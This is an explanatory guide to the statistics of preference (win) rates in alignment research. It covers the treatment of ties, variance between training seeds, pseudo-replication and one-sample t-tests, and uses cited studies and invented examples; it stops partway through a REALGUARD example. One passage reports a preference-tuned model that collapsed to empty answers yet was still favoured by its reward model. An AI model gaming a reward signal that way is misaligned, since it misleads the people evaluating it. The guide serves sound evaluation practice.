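# Testing whether an aligned model's preference rate differs from chance across repeated runs

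## What a preference rate measures and what a significance test asks

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. In much of this work, researchers train a language model further on examples or feedback that show the behaviour they want, then have to find out whether its answers improved. Most of that behaviour, such as giving advice on a family quarrel, can't be marked right or wrong like a sum, so researchers often put two answers side by side and ask someone to choose.

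The preference rate, which most papers call a win rate, is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the tested model's answer to the baseline's, with a tie counting one half. The judge is a person or another language model. The baseline is the model that supplies the competing answers, often the same model without the new training. Two equally good models should produce a rate of 50%, the chance level, although a judge's habits can shift it. Papers often average the rate over a few repetitions of the experiment and claim that it is reliably above or below 50%.

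### One comparison from start to finish

In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) trained a small Arabic–English model to answer in line with Islamic ethical and legal traditions by adding about 2,800 example answers, curated by experts, to its ordinary training data. The baseline had the same training without these examples. Three senior scholars wrote 50 new prompts each, and both models answered all 150. Each scholar then judged every pair of answers, giving 450 verdicts in total. The scholars saw each prompt with its two answers in random order, without the models' names, and chose one of four verdicts: the first is better, the second is better, both are good and tie, or both fail. The model with the extra examples won 51.3% of the verdicts and the baseline won 14.4%; 19.8% were ties, and in 14.4% both answers failed.

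Any single verdict depends on the prompt that came up, on the answers the two models happened to generate and on how the judge happened to decide. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, define the rate as an average over all of this:

$$\text{rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[\Pr(\text{judge prefers } y \text{ to } y_0 \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the tested model's answer, $y_0$ is the baseline's answer, and each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the prompts or answers that could have occurred in that place. Their version does not allow ties. They prove that only this score, or a variant that rescales the judge's probabilities without changing their order, meets two conditions. First, with one fixed prompt and one fixed answer on each side, the score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the tested answer.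 Second, the score must weight every prompt and answer by how often it occurs, so a brilliant answer that a model gives one time in ten gets a weight of one tenth. A preference rate therefore depends on more than the tested model. For example, a model with a rate of 60% against a weak baseline can be worse than a model with a rate of 55% against a strong one.

Nobody can average over every possible prompt, so researchers estimate the rate from a sample. With $W$ wins, $L$ losses and $T$ ties in $N = W + L + T$ comparisons, the estimate is

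$$\hat{r} = \frac{W + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{N}$$

### Ties

A common rule counts a tie as half a win for each side. *CoArena* (2026), on rating AI agents that operate computers, adopts this rule as the standard approximation, and *LaoBench* (2025), a set of tests in the Lao language, also uses it. *RoVRM* (2024), on training models that handle images, drops ties from the denominator. Sencar and colleagues keep ties in the denominator but give no credit for them, and they report each outcome separately.

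The choice can move a result across the 50% line. Take an invented set of 100 comparisons with 45 wins, 35 losses and 20 ties:

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | (45 + 10) / 100 | 55% |
| Dropped | 45 / 80 | 56.25% |
| In the denominator, no credit | 45 / 100 | 45% |
| Counted as wins | (45 + 20) / 100 | 65% |

The rate exceeds 50% exactly when wins outnumber losses, whether ties count as half a win or are dropped. Compared with half credit, dropping ties multiplies the rate's distance from 50% by $N/(W+L)$, here from 5 points to 6.25. If ties stay in the denominator without credit, a rate below 50% can still mean more wins than losses, so the reader has to compare the two counts directly.

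The same arithmetic raises the 51.3% reported by Sencar and colleagues, which seems barely above chance, to 68.4% if ties and double failures count as half a win, and to about 78% if they are dropped. In a further experiment, the team also trained on some 5,400 preference pairs (a better and a worse answer to the same prompt) and compared the result with the model trained only on the example answers. The newer model won 28.0% of verdicts and lost 20.9%. Its preference rate under the half-win rule is 53.6%, but someone who took 28.0% for the preference rate would conclude that the extra training had done harm.

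*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for how well models follow instructions, defines its rate as wins plus half the ties, but elsewhere the paper counts a tie as a win. In the invented case above, the first rule gives 55% and the second gives 65%.

Half points can also arise when no judge declared a tie. *LaoBench* shows the judge each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and averages the two outcomes, so a judge that picks whichever answer comes first contributes 0.5. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) drops such contradictory pairs. *Before the Action* (2026) uses a five-step verdict, worth 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0 depending on how clearly one side is better. Failures can also count as ties. *LaoBench* records a tie if the verdict is still unreadable after one retry, and *CoArena* keeps "both unacceptable" as a separate label but scores it as a tie.

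The number of ties depends heavily on how researchers put the question, and also on the instructions they give the judge. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored answers one at a time used only about 20 distinct values, so 67% of pairs tied. Asking directly which of two answers was better cut the share to 3.9%. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, told language-model judges in increasingly strict terms to ignore citations and source labels. The judges stopped rewarding this decoration, but they also began to call ties on pairs where one answer was better. In the main set of such pairs, two human annotators had agreed on which answer was better in 91 of 100 cases. Zhao and colleagues therefore distinguish correct ties between equivalent answers and defensible ties on borderline pairs from ties that hide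 a real difference. Ties that hide a difference pull the rate towards 50% and make an improvement look smaller than it is.

A high share of ties doesn't show that two models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined three collections of votes from websites where users compare two anonymous chatbots, and found that 30–40% of the contests were draws. In a sample of 3,000, draws were about a third more likely on the easiest questions and on the most objective ones, as labeled by a language model. Draws were hardly more likely when the two models had similar ratings. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, finds more ties between closely matched models, but he measures closeness by how evenly the decisive votes split for each pair of models, and he looks only at pairs with many votes, so the two results may not conflict.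 Either way, the share of ties is worth reporting alongside the preference rate.

### An invented example with three training runs

Later sections analyse this invented example. A team trains a model three times from the same starting point and on the same data, changing only the seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the training data. Each of the three trained models answers the same 200 prompts, and the same judge compares each answer with the answer from one unchanged baseline. The judge always picks a winner.

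| Training seed | Wins out of 200 | Run-level rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 54% |
| 2 | 114 | 57% |
| 3 | 120 | 60% |

A run-level rate is the preference rate from a single run. For $n$ runs with rates $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the mean, the sample standard deviation (SD) and the standard error (SE) are

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i, \qquad \text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar r)^2}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{\text{SD}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

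In the invented example the mean is (54 + 57 + 60)/3 = 57%. The three rates differ from it by −3, 0 and +3 points. The squares of these deviations add up to 18, and dividing by $n - 1 = 2$ gives 9, so the SD is 3 points. The SE is $3/\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ points. The divisor is $n-1$ because the deviations are measured from the sample's own mean, which is at least as close to the data as the true mean is, so dividing by $n$ would understate the spread.

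The standard deviation (SD) measures how much the preference rate varies between training runs, and adding runs does not systematically shrink it. The standard error (SE) measures the uncertainty in the mean rate and shrinks as independent runs are added. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimated mean, computed by a method that would capture the true mean in 95% of repetitions of the whole experiment.

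### The null hypothesis and the p-value

A significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference, called the null hypothesis. Lee writes it as $p = 0.5$, where $p$ is the probability that an evaluator prefers one model's answer to the other's, and measures the size of a difference by the margin $\delta = p - 0.5$. In the invented example, the null hypothesis is that the run-level rates would average 50% if the team kept training with new seeds forever. The team's three runs averaged 57%, and the test assesses whether a mean like that would be surprising if the long-run average were 50%.

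The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold, of a result at least as far from 50% as the one observed. As a smaller, invented example, suppose a judge makes ten independent comparisons between two equally good models, and each model has a 50% chance of winning each comparison. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of wins and losses for one model, 56 contain eight or more wins. In a one-sided test for a win rate above 50%, eight wins give a p-value of 56/1,024, or 0.055, and nine wins give 11/1,024, or 0.011.

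The significance level is the threshold that researchers fix in advance, usually 0.05. If the p-value is at or below it, they reject the null hypothesis and call the result significant. With ten comparisons, significance at the 0.05 level requires nine or more wins.

Such a rule can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a significant result when no difference exists. The nine-win rule has a false positive rate of 1.1%, below the permitted 5%, because wins come in whole numbers and the next looser rule, eight wins, would exceed 5%. A false negative is a real difference that the test misses. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. If the tested model truly wins 70% of comparisons, it wins at least nine out of ten only 15% of the time, so the test has 15% power and misses this sizeable advantage in 85% of attempts.

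More data raise power, and small margins need a great deal of it. For a test at the 0.05 level that looks in both directions and has 90% power, Lee gives the approximation

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

where $n$ counts independent verdicts other than ties. A true rate of 56% needs about 731 of them. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

A result that misses the threshold is therefore poor evidence that two models are equal, as Lee stresses throughout. The further experiment by Sencar and colleagues, with 28.0% wins against 20.9% losses, is an example. Three verdicts on the same pair of answers are not independent, so the team took a majority vote for each prompt and then tested the prompts with a clear winner against 50%. The three scholars reached no majority on a quarter of the prompts, which left fewer to test. The p-value was 0.166, and it applies to the majority votes, not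 to the percentages reported beside it. The team correctly calls the improvement "directional but statistically inconclusive".

### Two misreadings

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the two models are equal, so a value of 0.05 does not mean there is a 5% chance that they are equal, though people often read it that way. The probability that two models are equal, given a significant result, also depends on how often new training methods work. In another invented example, a laboratory tests 100 changes to its training, of which 20 help and 80 do nothing, with a false positive rate of 5% and a power of 50%. It can expect ten true detections and four false positives, so 4 of the 14 significant results, or 29%, come from changes that did nothing. If only 5 of the 100 changes help, the share rises to about two thirds.

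The other mistake is to read "significant" as "large". By Lee's formula, about 26,300 independent verdicts would give a 90% chance of detecting that a true preference rate of 51% differs from chance. The p-value could be tiny even though users would still prefer the baseline's answer 49 times in 100.

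## What counts as a repeated run

When researchers report a preference rate "over three runs", they may have trained three models, or trained one model and had its answers judged three times. The mean and SD can look the same in both cases, but only separately trained models show how the training method is likely to perform when someone uses it again.

### Four steps that researchers can repeat

A team can repeat the training, the generation of answers, the judging or the choice of prompts, and hold the other steps fixed.

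| Repeated step | Claim that the repetition supports |
|---|---|
| Training with a new seed | The training method produces models that beat this baseline on these prompts |
| Generating answers again from one checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained model) | This one model beats the baseline on these prompts, whichever answers it happens to produce |
| Judging the same answers again | This judge reliably prefers these particular answers |
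| Drawing new prompts | This one model also beats the baseline on other prompts from the same source |

A claim about the training method on prompts in general needs new seeds and new prompts together.

Generating answers again can change them only if the model picks its words partly at random. With greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely next word, a second pass normally produces the same answers. A language-model judge that decodes greedily will likewise return nearly the same verdicts each time. If three such judging runs all give 57%, the SD of zero shows that the judge is consistent but gives no evidence that a retrained model would also reach 57%.

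"Training with a new seed" can also mean repeating all of the training or only part of it. Many teams train a model first on example answers and then on preferences. If they repeat only the second stage, the spread between runs doesn't include random variation from the first.

The baseline raises a similar problem. In the invented example, all three trained models are compared with the same baseline, so if its training happened to produce an unusually weak model, all three rates are too high by a similar amount. Training the tested model with more seeds won't reveal this. To claim that one training method beats another, the team has to retrain the baseline as well as the tested model.

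### The variance of the mean rate

Suppose a team trains $n$ models and compares each with the same baseline on the same $m$ prompts. Let $y_{ij}$ be the score for run $i$ on prompt $j$: 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a tie. Each score splits into four parts:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + t_i + p_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the long-run preference rate over all possible training runs and prompts. The term $t_i$ is the amount by which run $i$ does better or worse than the average run, and $p_j$ is the amount by which prompt $j$ favours the tested models more or less than the average prompt does. The residual $e_{ij}$ holds everything else, such as a particular model's strength on a particular prompt, a lucky answer or a wavering judge. Let $\sigma_T^2$, $\sigma_P^2$ and $\sigma_R^2$ be the variances of these three terms. If the team draws runs and prompts independently, the variance of the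 mean rate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar r) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{nm}$$

Adding training seeds raises $n$, which shrinks the training and residual terms, while adding prompts raises $m$, which shrinks the prompt and residual terms. Generating or judging answers again changes neither $n$ nor $m$ and averages out only the part of the residual that comes from randomness in generation or judging.

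Adding runs on the same prompts doesn't change $\sigma_P^2/m$. If the 200 prompts happen to suit the tested model, they suit it in every run. The SD between runs doesn't include this error either, because the average of the $p_j$ enters every run-level rate equally and cancels when the team subtracts the mean. The squared SD therefore estimates $\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_R^2/m$, and the usual standard error, $\text{SD}/\sqrt{n}$, covers the training and residual terms but misses the prompt term.

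The three rates in the invented example aren't enough to estimate each variance, so the variances here are also invented. In squared percentage points, they are 2 for training, 1,050 for prompts and 1,400 for the residual. They give an expected squared SD between runs of $2 + 1{,}400/200 = 9$, which matches the example's SD of 3 points, and they add up to about 2,450, the variance of a single win-or-loss verdict when the win rate is 57%. For the row with four answers per prompt, half the residual comes from random choices in generation.

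| Design | Training term | Prompt term | Residual term | True SE (points) | $\text{SD}/\sqrt{n}$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seeds, same 200 prompts | 0.67 | 5.25 | 2.33 | 2.87 | 1.73 |
| 3 seeds, same 200 prompts, four answers per prompt | 0.67 | 5.25 | 1.46 | 2.72 | 1.46 |
| 12 seeds, same 200 prompts | 0.17 | 5.25 | 0.58 | 2.45 | 0.87 |
| 3 seeds, same 800 prompts | 0.67 | 1.31 | 0.58 | 1.60 | 1.12 |
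| 3 seeds, 200 different prompts for each | 0.67 | 1.75 | 2.33 | 2.18 | 2.18 |

With these values, nine more training runs lower the true standard error only from 2.87 to 2.45 points, and further runs could never lower it below 2.29, the square root of 5.25. The standard error that the team would report falls to 0.87, so extra seeds on a fixed set of prompts can make a result look about three times as precise as it is. Giving each seed its own 200 prompts requires no extra comparisons and includes the prompt variance in the SD, so the reported standard error is right on average. But the team can then no longer compare the three models on the same prompts.

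A team can leave out the prompt term if its claim is only about the prompts it used, as with a fixed benchmark. The 1.73 points then measure how much the mean on those 200 prompts would vary with other seeds. To estimate the three variances separately, a team needs the verdict for every prompt in every run and a statistical model that accounts for both prompts and runs.

### A Greek fine-tuning study that changed only the seed

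The invented training variance of 2 corresponds to an SD of only 1.4 points, and real training can be far less stable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained open models to reason in Greek and compared training recipes by one accuracy score each. The best of 15 trained versions scored 76.5, no better than the 77.2 of the model they started from. For several weeks they blamed the data and built five more training sets. Then they trained one recipe three times, changing only the seed.

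The seed set the order of the training data and the starting values of the small group of weights that training adjusts. The test questions stayed the same and the model decoded greedily, so neither the choice of questions nor random sampling could change the score.

| Seed | Mean score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
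| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The SD is 4.4 points, and the 7.7-point gap between the best and worst seeds is larger than every difference between recipes that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had been trying to explain. A benchmark of 1,000 questions would normally have an error bar of ±3.4 points, which covers only sampling error, or how much the score depends on which questions the test contains. They put the training variation at roughly twice the error bar. The true ratio may be somewhat higher, since ±3.4 is probably a 95% margin. A simple accuracy of 76% on 1,000 independent questions has a standard error of only about 1.4 points.

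They also calculated how many seeds they would have needed to tell two recipes apart at a 5% significance level with 90% power. Detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Both were beyond their budget. These numbers are rough because three runs give an imprecise estimate of the SD. The estimate was 4.4 points, but its 95% interval extends from 2.3 to 27.7. For the largest effect, the same formula gives 3 seeds per recipe at the low end of that interval and about 400 at the high end.

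The scores also aren't spread evenly around their mean. Two of the three runs scored near 76, and the third scored far lower, mainly on logic questions and on giving the answer in the requested form. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this as an occasional failure that might affect about one run in three, but three runs are too few to estimate that frequency reliably.

The recipes differed in how they combined reasoning examples with ordinary instruction examples. One comparison between them gave an accuracy gap of 6.9 points across 15 separately trained models. This difference did hold up in a permutation test (p = 0.0008), which reshuffles the recipe labels many times and counts how often a gap that large arises by chance. The gap is smaller than the 7.7 points between two seeds, but it is based on many training runs instead of one per recipe.

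The study measured accuracy by marking each answer right or wrong against a fixed key. No judge compared two models, so the study's 4.4 points can't be used as the SD of a preference rate. Even within the study, variation between seeds depended heavily on the measure. All three models reasoned in Greek almost all the time, and their typical reasoning lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words. The share of Greek was already near its maximum, so we can infer little from its stability, but the lengths could have varied much more than they did.

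### Seed variation in preference-tuned models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports preference rates for small models, of up to 7 billion parameters, trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer in a pair and less likely to give the rejected one. In the online version, the model being trained also generated the candidate answers during training. The study tested whether choosing informative pairs for labelling works better than choosing pairs at random. For each combination of model, judge, task and selection method, the team trained with three seeds and measured the preference rate against the model before DPO. The starting model and the pool of prompts stayed fixed, so the spread across seeds reflects the DPO stage alone.

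Across the 54 combinations, the SD ranges from 0.1 to 38.7 points. The median is 2.7, close to the 3 points of the invented example, but nine combinations exceed 10 points. The largest SD came from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained to give harmless answers, whose mean was 73.7%. Two runs near 96% and one near 29% would produce those figures. Oh and colleagues attribute such spreads to individual seeds collapsing, and also found large losses on standard ability tests in these settings. All nine combinations above 10 points used small reward models (models that give each answer a score) as judges. With judges from the GPT-5 family, no SD exceeded 5.2 points.

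A model can collapse without lowering its preference rate. In one run that Oh and colleagues followed step by step, the model ended up returning only empty answers, yet the reward model still preferred it to the starting model more than 70% of the time. Similar rates from three seeds therefore don't prove that training went equally well each time.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated more of the process. They trained three models on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans, mixed in eleven proportions, and measured which group's answers the models favoured. Their agreement score is the number of answers that match one group divided by the number that match either group. Like a preference rate, it runs from 0 to 1 and is neutral at 0.5, but it doesn't involve a judge comparing two models.

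All their training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. Some models then went through DPO or GRPO, a method that samples several answers from the model and rewards the better ones, or through both. For each of three seeds, the team repeated every stage from the beginning. They calculated the SD at each of the eleven mixtures and combined the results as a root mean square, shown here in percentage points:

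| Model | SFT only | SFT, DPO | SFT, GRPO | SFT, DPO, GRPO | SFT, GRPO, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 3.3 | 2.3 | 6.4 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.3 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 7.6 |

DPO directly after SFT gave a smaller spread than SFT alone on all three models. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO can add variation because its training depends on the model's own random answers. But ending with DPO after GRPO gave the smallest spread on Qwen and the largest on the other two models. The main finding, that training exaggerates any imbalance in the data, appeared with all three seeds.

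Some teams find very little variation between seeds. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconstruct a text from the internal state of another model that had read it. A language-model judge scored, from 0 to 1, how well the reconstruction answered questions about the original. Across five seeds, DPO raised the score for general meaning by an average of 0.089 (SD 0.010) and the score for details by 0.070 (SD 0.009). The team calculated each gain within a single seed, which cancelled any random variation that affected the scores before and after DPO equally. These scores measure recovered information, not preference between two models, and they are averaged over 1,560 test texts from six sources. The gain on Wikipedia texts was the smallest and varied more between seeds relative to its size.

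None of these SDs isolates the training variance, because each also includes the residual divided by the number of prompts or questions. With the invented values and 200 prompts, the residual alone would produce an SD of about 2.6 points between runs, even if every seed produced an equally good model. An SD of 2 or 3 points on a small test set may therefore come mostly from the residual, but one of 20 or 30 points almost certainly reflects differences in training. The SDs also vary so widely between experiments that a team has to measure its own rather than borrow one.

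### Pseudo-replication

The invented example has three runs of 200 verdicts each. These 600 verdicts depend on each other because they come from three trained models and 200 prompts. Treating them as independent observations is called pseudo-replication, and it gives a standard error of 2.02 points, whereas the first row of the design table gives 2.87.

Repeated judging is the most extreme case of this problem. The second invented run alone had 114 wins out of 200. If the verdicts are independent, a two-sided test against 50% gives a p-value of about 0.05. If a perfectly consistent judge goes through the same answers ten times, the count becomes 1,140 wins out of 2,000 and the same test gives about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, even though the repeats add no new information. Sencar and colleagues took majority votes to avoid a milder form of this problem.

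*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) reports a case where readers can compare both ways of counting. A text embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, and programs treat texts with similar numbers as related. Ordinary embeddings place "it should be legal" close to "it should be illegal" because the wording is almost the same. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe retrained an embedding to place people's own opinions closer to statements they agree with. They tested it on data from online deliberations, where participants write down a view and rate statements by others. Each test item is a triplet: a participant's own text, a statement the participant rated higher and one they rated lower. The embedding gets the triplet right if it places the higher-rated statement closer to the participant's text.

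When each participant counts as one observation, accuracy rose by an average of 2.0 points across 442 people. The retrained embedding did better for 51.6% of them, worse for 31.2% and equally well for the rest. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the participants' gains and losses by size, gives p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁹. The results can also be counted by triplet. The two embeddings disagreed on 24,834 triplets, and the retrained one was right on 14,891 of these. McNemar's test, which checks whether such disagreements split evenly, gives p = 9.5 × 10⁻²¹⁸.

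The triplets are far from independent, because all the triplets from one participant share that person's text and each statement appears in many of them. Someone who likes 20 statements and dislikes 20 others supplies only 40 ratings but 400 triplets. If the retrained embedding happens to place this person's text well, hundreds of triplets become correct together, and McNemar's test counts each one as separate evidence.

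Pseudo-replication may not explain the whole gap between the p-values, because the two tests also use the data differently. The Wilcoxon test uses the size of each participant's gain and counts every participant once. McNemar's test uses only whether each answer was right or wrong, and it gives most weight to people who rated many statements. Changing the test while keeping the participant as the unit matters much less here. A paired t-test on the 442 participants gives a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, about five times the Wilcoxon value.

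One of the eleven datasets accounts for much of the extreme figure. In a conversation among residents of Bowling Green, 67 participants gained 0.7 points on average. The Wilcoxon test gives a modest p = 0.030, while McNemar's test gives 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁸⁹. In the smallest datasets, counting participants and counting triplets lead to opposite conclusions. A conversation about Seattle's minimum wage had only four participants in the test, too few for a two-sided Wilcoxon test to give a p-value below 0.125. The Wilcoxon test gave 0.75, while McNemar's test on the same four people's triplets gave 0.041, which many readers would accept as significant.

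Both pooled p-values come from a single training seed. They can support the claim that this retrained embedding serves participants better than the original, but even with 442 participants they are no evidence of what a second training run would produce. Blair and colleagues treat the comparison of training recipes as a separate question and use five training runs with different seeds, which are the independent observations for a claim about the method. Averaged over the eleven datasets, accuracy rose from 65.2% to 68.6%, with an SD of 0.2 points between seeds.

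## The t-test of run-level rates against 50%

If each training run counts as one observation, the invented example has three data points: 54%, 57% and 60%. Their mean is 7 points above chance. Whether 7 points is a lot depends on how much the mean would vary if the team trained another three models, so the t-test divides the 7 points by an estimate of that variation.

### From the standard error to the t-statistic

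Suppose run-level rates follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a true SD of $\sigma$. The mean of $n$ independent runs then follows a narrower normal curve with an SD of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If the null hypothesis holds, so that the long-run mean is 50%, the quantity

$$Z = \frac{\bar r - 50}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}$$

follows the standard normal curve, with mean 0 and SD 1. If the team knew that $\sigma$ was 3 points, $Z$ would be 4.04 in the invented example. The one-tailed p-value, which counts only means at least that far above 50%, would be about 0.00003.

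The team doesn't know $\sigma$, so it has to use the SD of its own three runs instead:

$$t = \frac{\bar r - 50}{\text{SD}/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{57 - 50}{3/\sqrt{3}} = \frac{7}{1.73} = 4.04$$

$t$ and $Z$ have the same numerator, but $t$ varies more because its denominator also depends on chance. Three runs sometimes land close together by luck, and their small SD then makes $t$ large even if the mean is close to 50%. With three normally distributed runs, the SD is less than half of $\sigma$ in 22% of cases, and $t$ is then more than twice as large as $Z$ in magnitude.

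To find how $t$ behaves under the null hypothesis, write it as

$$t = \frac{Z}{\sqrt{V/(n-1)}}, \qquad V = \frac{(n-1)\,\text{SD}^2}{\sigma^2}$$

For normal data, $V$ is independent of $Z$ and has the same distribution as a sum of $n-1$ squared independent standard normal values (a chi-squared distribution). The unknown $\sigma$ cancels, so the distribution of $t$ depends only on $n-1$, the degrees of freedom (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Student distribution*). There are $n-1$ degrees of freedom because the deviations from the sample mean add up to zero. In the invented example, the deviations are −3, 0 and +3, and any two of them determine the third.

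W. S. Gosset, who worked at the Guinness brewery in Dublin, published this distribution in 1908 under the name Student. He wanted to judge experiments that were too costly to repeat often. In *The Probable Error of a Mean*, he warned that the normal curve gives "a false feeling of security" in small samples. To check his result, he wrote the heights and finger lengths of 3,000 criminals on cards, shuffled them and drew 750 samples of four. The ratios of error to SD in these samples closely matched his curve.

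The t-distribution has heavier tails than the normal curve, so a small sample needs a larger $t$ to reach significance. These thresholds for the 0.05 level come from MathWorld's *Student's t-Distribution*:

| Runs | Degrees of freedom | One-tailed threshold | Two-tailed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6.31 | 12.71 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.92 | 4.30 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.35 | 3.18 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.13 | 2.78 |
| 11 | 10 | 1.81 | 2.23 |
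| Normal curve | – | 1.64 | 1.96 |

### The exact p-value for three runs

Most t-distributions need software or a printed table, but with three runs a pocket calculator is enough. Student gives the area below his ratio $z$ as $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sin\theta$, where $\tan\theta = z$. He computed the SD with $n$ in the denominator, so for three runs $z = t/\sqrt2$. Substituting this gives $\sin\theta = t/\sqrt{2+t^2}$, and the area above $t$ is

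$$p = \frac12 - \frac{t}{2\sqrt{2+t^2}}$$

In the invented example $t^2 = 16.33$, so $\sqrt{t^2 + 2} = 4.28$ and $p = 0.5 - 4.04/8.56 = 0.028$, about a thousand times the value from the normal curve. The two-tailed p-value, which also counts means equally far below 50%, is twice as large, 0.056. For a test of whether the rate is below 50%, $-t$ replaces $t$ in the formula.

### Independent runs

The formula for $t$ assumes that one run's luck carries no information about another's. If every pair of runs has a correlation of $\rho$, the true standard error exceeds the calculated one by a factor of about

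$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

Correlated runs resemble each other, so their SD is too small, and their errors don't cancel as well in the mean. With three runs and a correlation of 0.5, these two effects together double $t$. The invented example's $t$ should then be 2.02 instead of 4.04, which raises its one-tailed p-value from 0.028 to 0.09. Student had noticed that SDs estimated from successive laboratory experiments were nearly always too low.

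Whether training runs are independent depends on what is being claimed about them. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, the preference-training runs for each method start from the same supervised model and use the same preference data and test questions. They can be independent repetitions of the preference stage, but not of the whole training process.

### Rates that don't follow a bell curve

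Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, list ways that scores from training runs can depart from a normal distribution. A success rate can't go below 0 or above 1, and scores can be skewed or form two separate clusters. Preference rates can depart from a normal distribution in the same ways.

The limits at 0% and 100% hardly matter when rates vary by a few points around 57%. Closer to a limit, the normal curve no longer fits. For example, invented rates of 90%, 95% and 99% give a 95% confidence interval that extends to an impossible 106%, although the conclusion that the mean exceeds 50% still holds.

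Skew matters more. Occasional failed runs give the rates a long tail on the low side, so the samples with the highest means tend to have the smallest SDs, which makes $t$ large. Student expected skew to do little harm because a sample with an unusually high mean would tend to have a large SD as well, keeping $t$ moderate. That is true if the long tail is on the high side.

A hypothetical training method produces runs that normally score about 53%, with an SD of 1 point, but one run in five fails and scores 38%. The long-run mean is exactly 50%, so a significant result is a false positive. With three runs, there is a 51% chance that none fails. The rates then cluster around 53%, and the team can't tell from them that runs sometimes fail. A one-tailed t-test at the 0.05 level gives a significant result in 93% of those cases, so the overall false positive rate is about 48%.

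An extreme run has the opposite effect. If the third rate in the invented example were 75% instead of 60%, the mean would rise to 62%, but the SD would rise from 3 to 11.4 points and the one-tailed p-value from 0.028 to 0.10, even though the third model did better. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, the unstable Llama model has a mean of 73.7% and an SD of 38.7 points, which give a $t$ of only 1.06 and a one-tailed p-value of 0.20.

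### One common distribution

All runs must use the same recipe. If a team lowers the learning rate after a poor first run, the later runs estimate the mean of a different recipe. A team that restarts failed runs without reporting it estimates the mean of successful runs only, and should limit its claim to those. In the invented method with one failure in five, that mean is 53%, while someone who trains a model once can expect 50% on average.

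### When all runs give the same rate

*CARE* (2026), a paper on a method for further training language models, reports a win rate against GPT-4.1 of 45.0% for each of three training seeds. The SD is zero, so $t$ would be −5 divided by zero, which is undefined. Earlier in training, the same three runs scored 35%, 36% and 35%, which gives a $t$ of −44, so a one-point difference in one run is enough to make $t$ finite. Student also found an SD of zero in three of his samples, and he attributed it to the rounding from recording measurements in wide groups.

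Preference rates come in steps too. On *CARE*'s 300 prompts, one verdict changes the rate by a third of a percentage point, so three different models can easily tie. The main experiment, a separate run, ended at 47%, which suggests the true SD isn't zero. An average can also hide variation. Two runs in *CaveBench* both scored 57.2% overall, but on the questions about four events one scored 57.0% and the other 55.0%. When the SD is zero or nearly zero, the t-test can't distinguish a very stable method from runs that agree by coincidence.

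### A fixed baseline

When the baseline is one fixed checkpoint, as in the invented example, the t-test can only support the claim that the method's models beat that checkpoint. That is often what readers want to know, for instance if the baseline is a widely used released model.

For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, so that other researchers could test claims about the training procedure and not just about one model. When the baseline has only one copy, they treat it as fixed and calculate uncertainty from the tested models' seeds and the test examples.

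*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this type, but it compares F1 scores instead of preference rates and uses another model's score as the baseline instead of 50%. The team trained models to detect harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals. The baseline model, GuardReasoner, writes out its reasoning before each decision, while REALGUARD reasons in internal states, which makes it over 12 times faster. An F1 score combines the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly with the share of relevant items the model found.

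For each of three model sizes, the team trained three times with different seeds and averaged F1 over the three tasks. It then ran a two-tailed one-sample t-test with 2 degrees of freedom:

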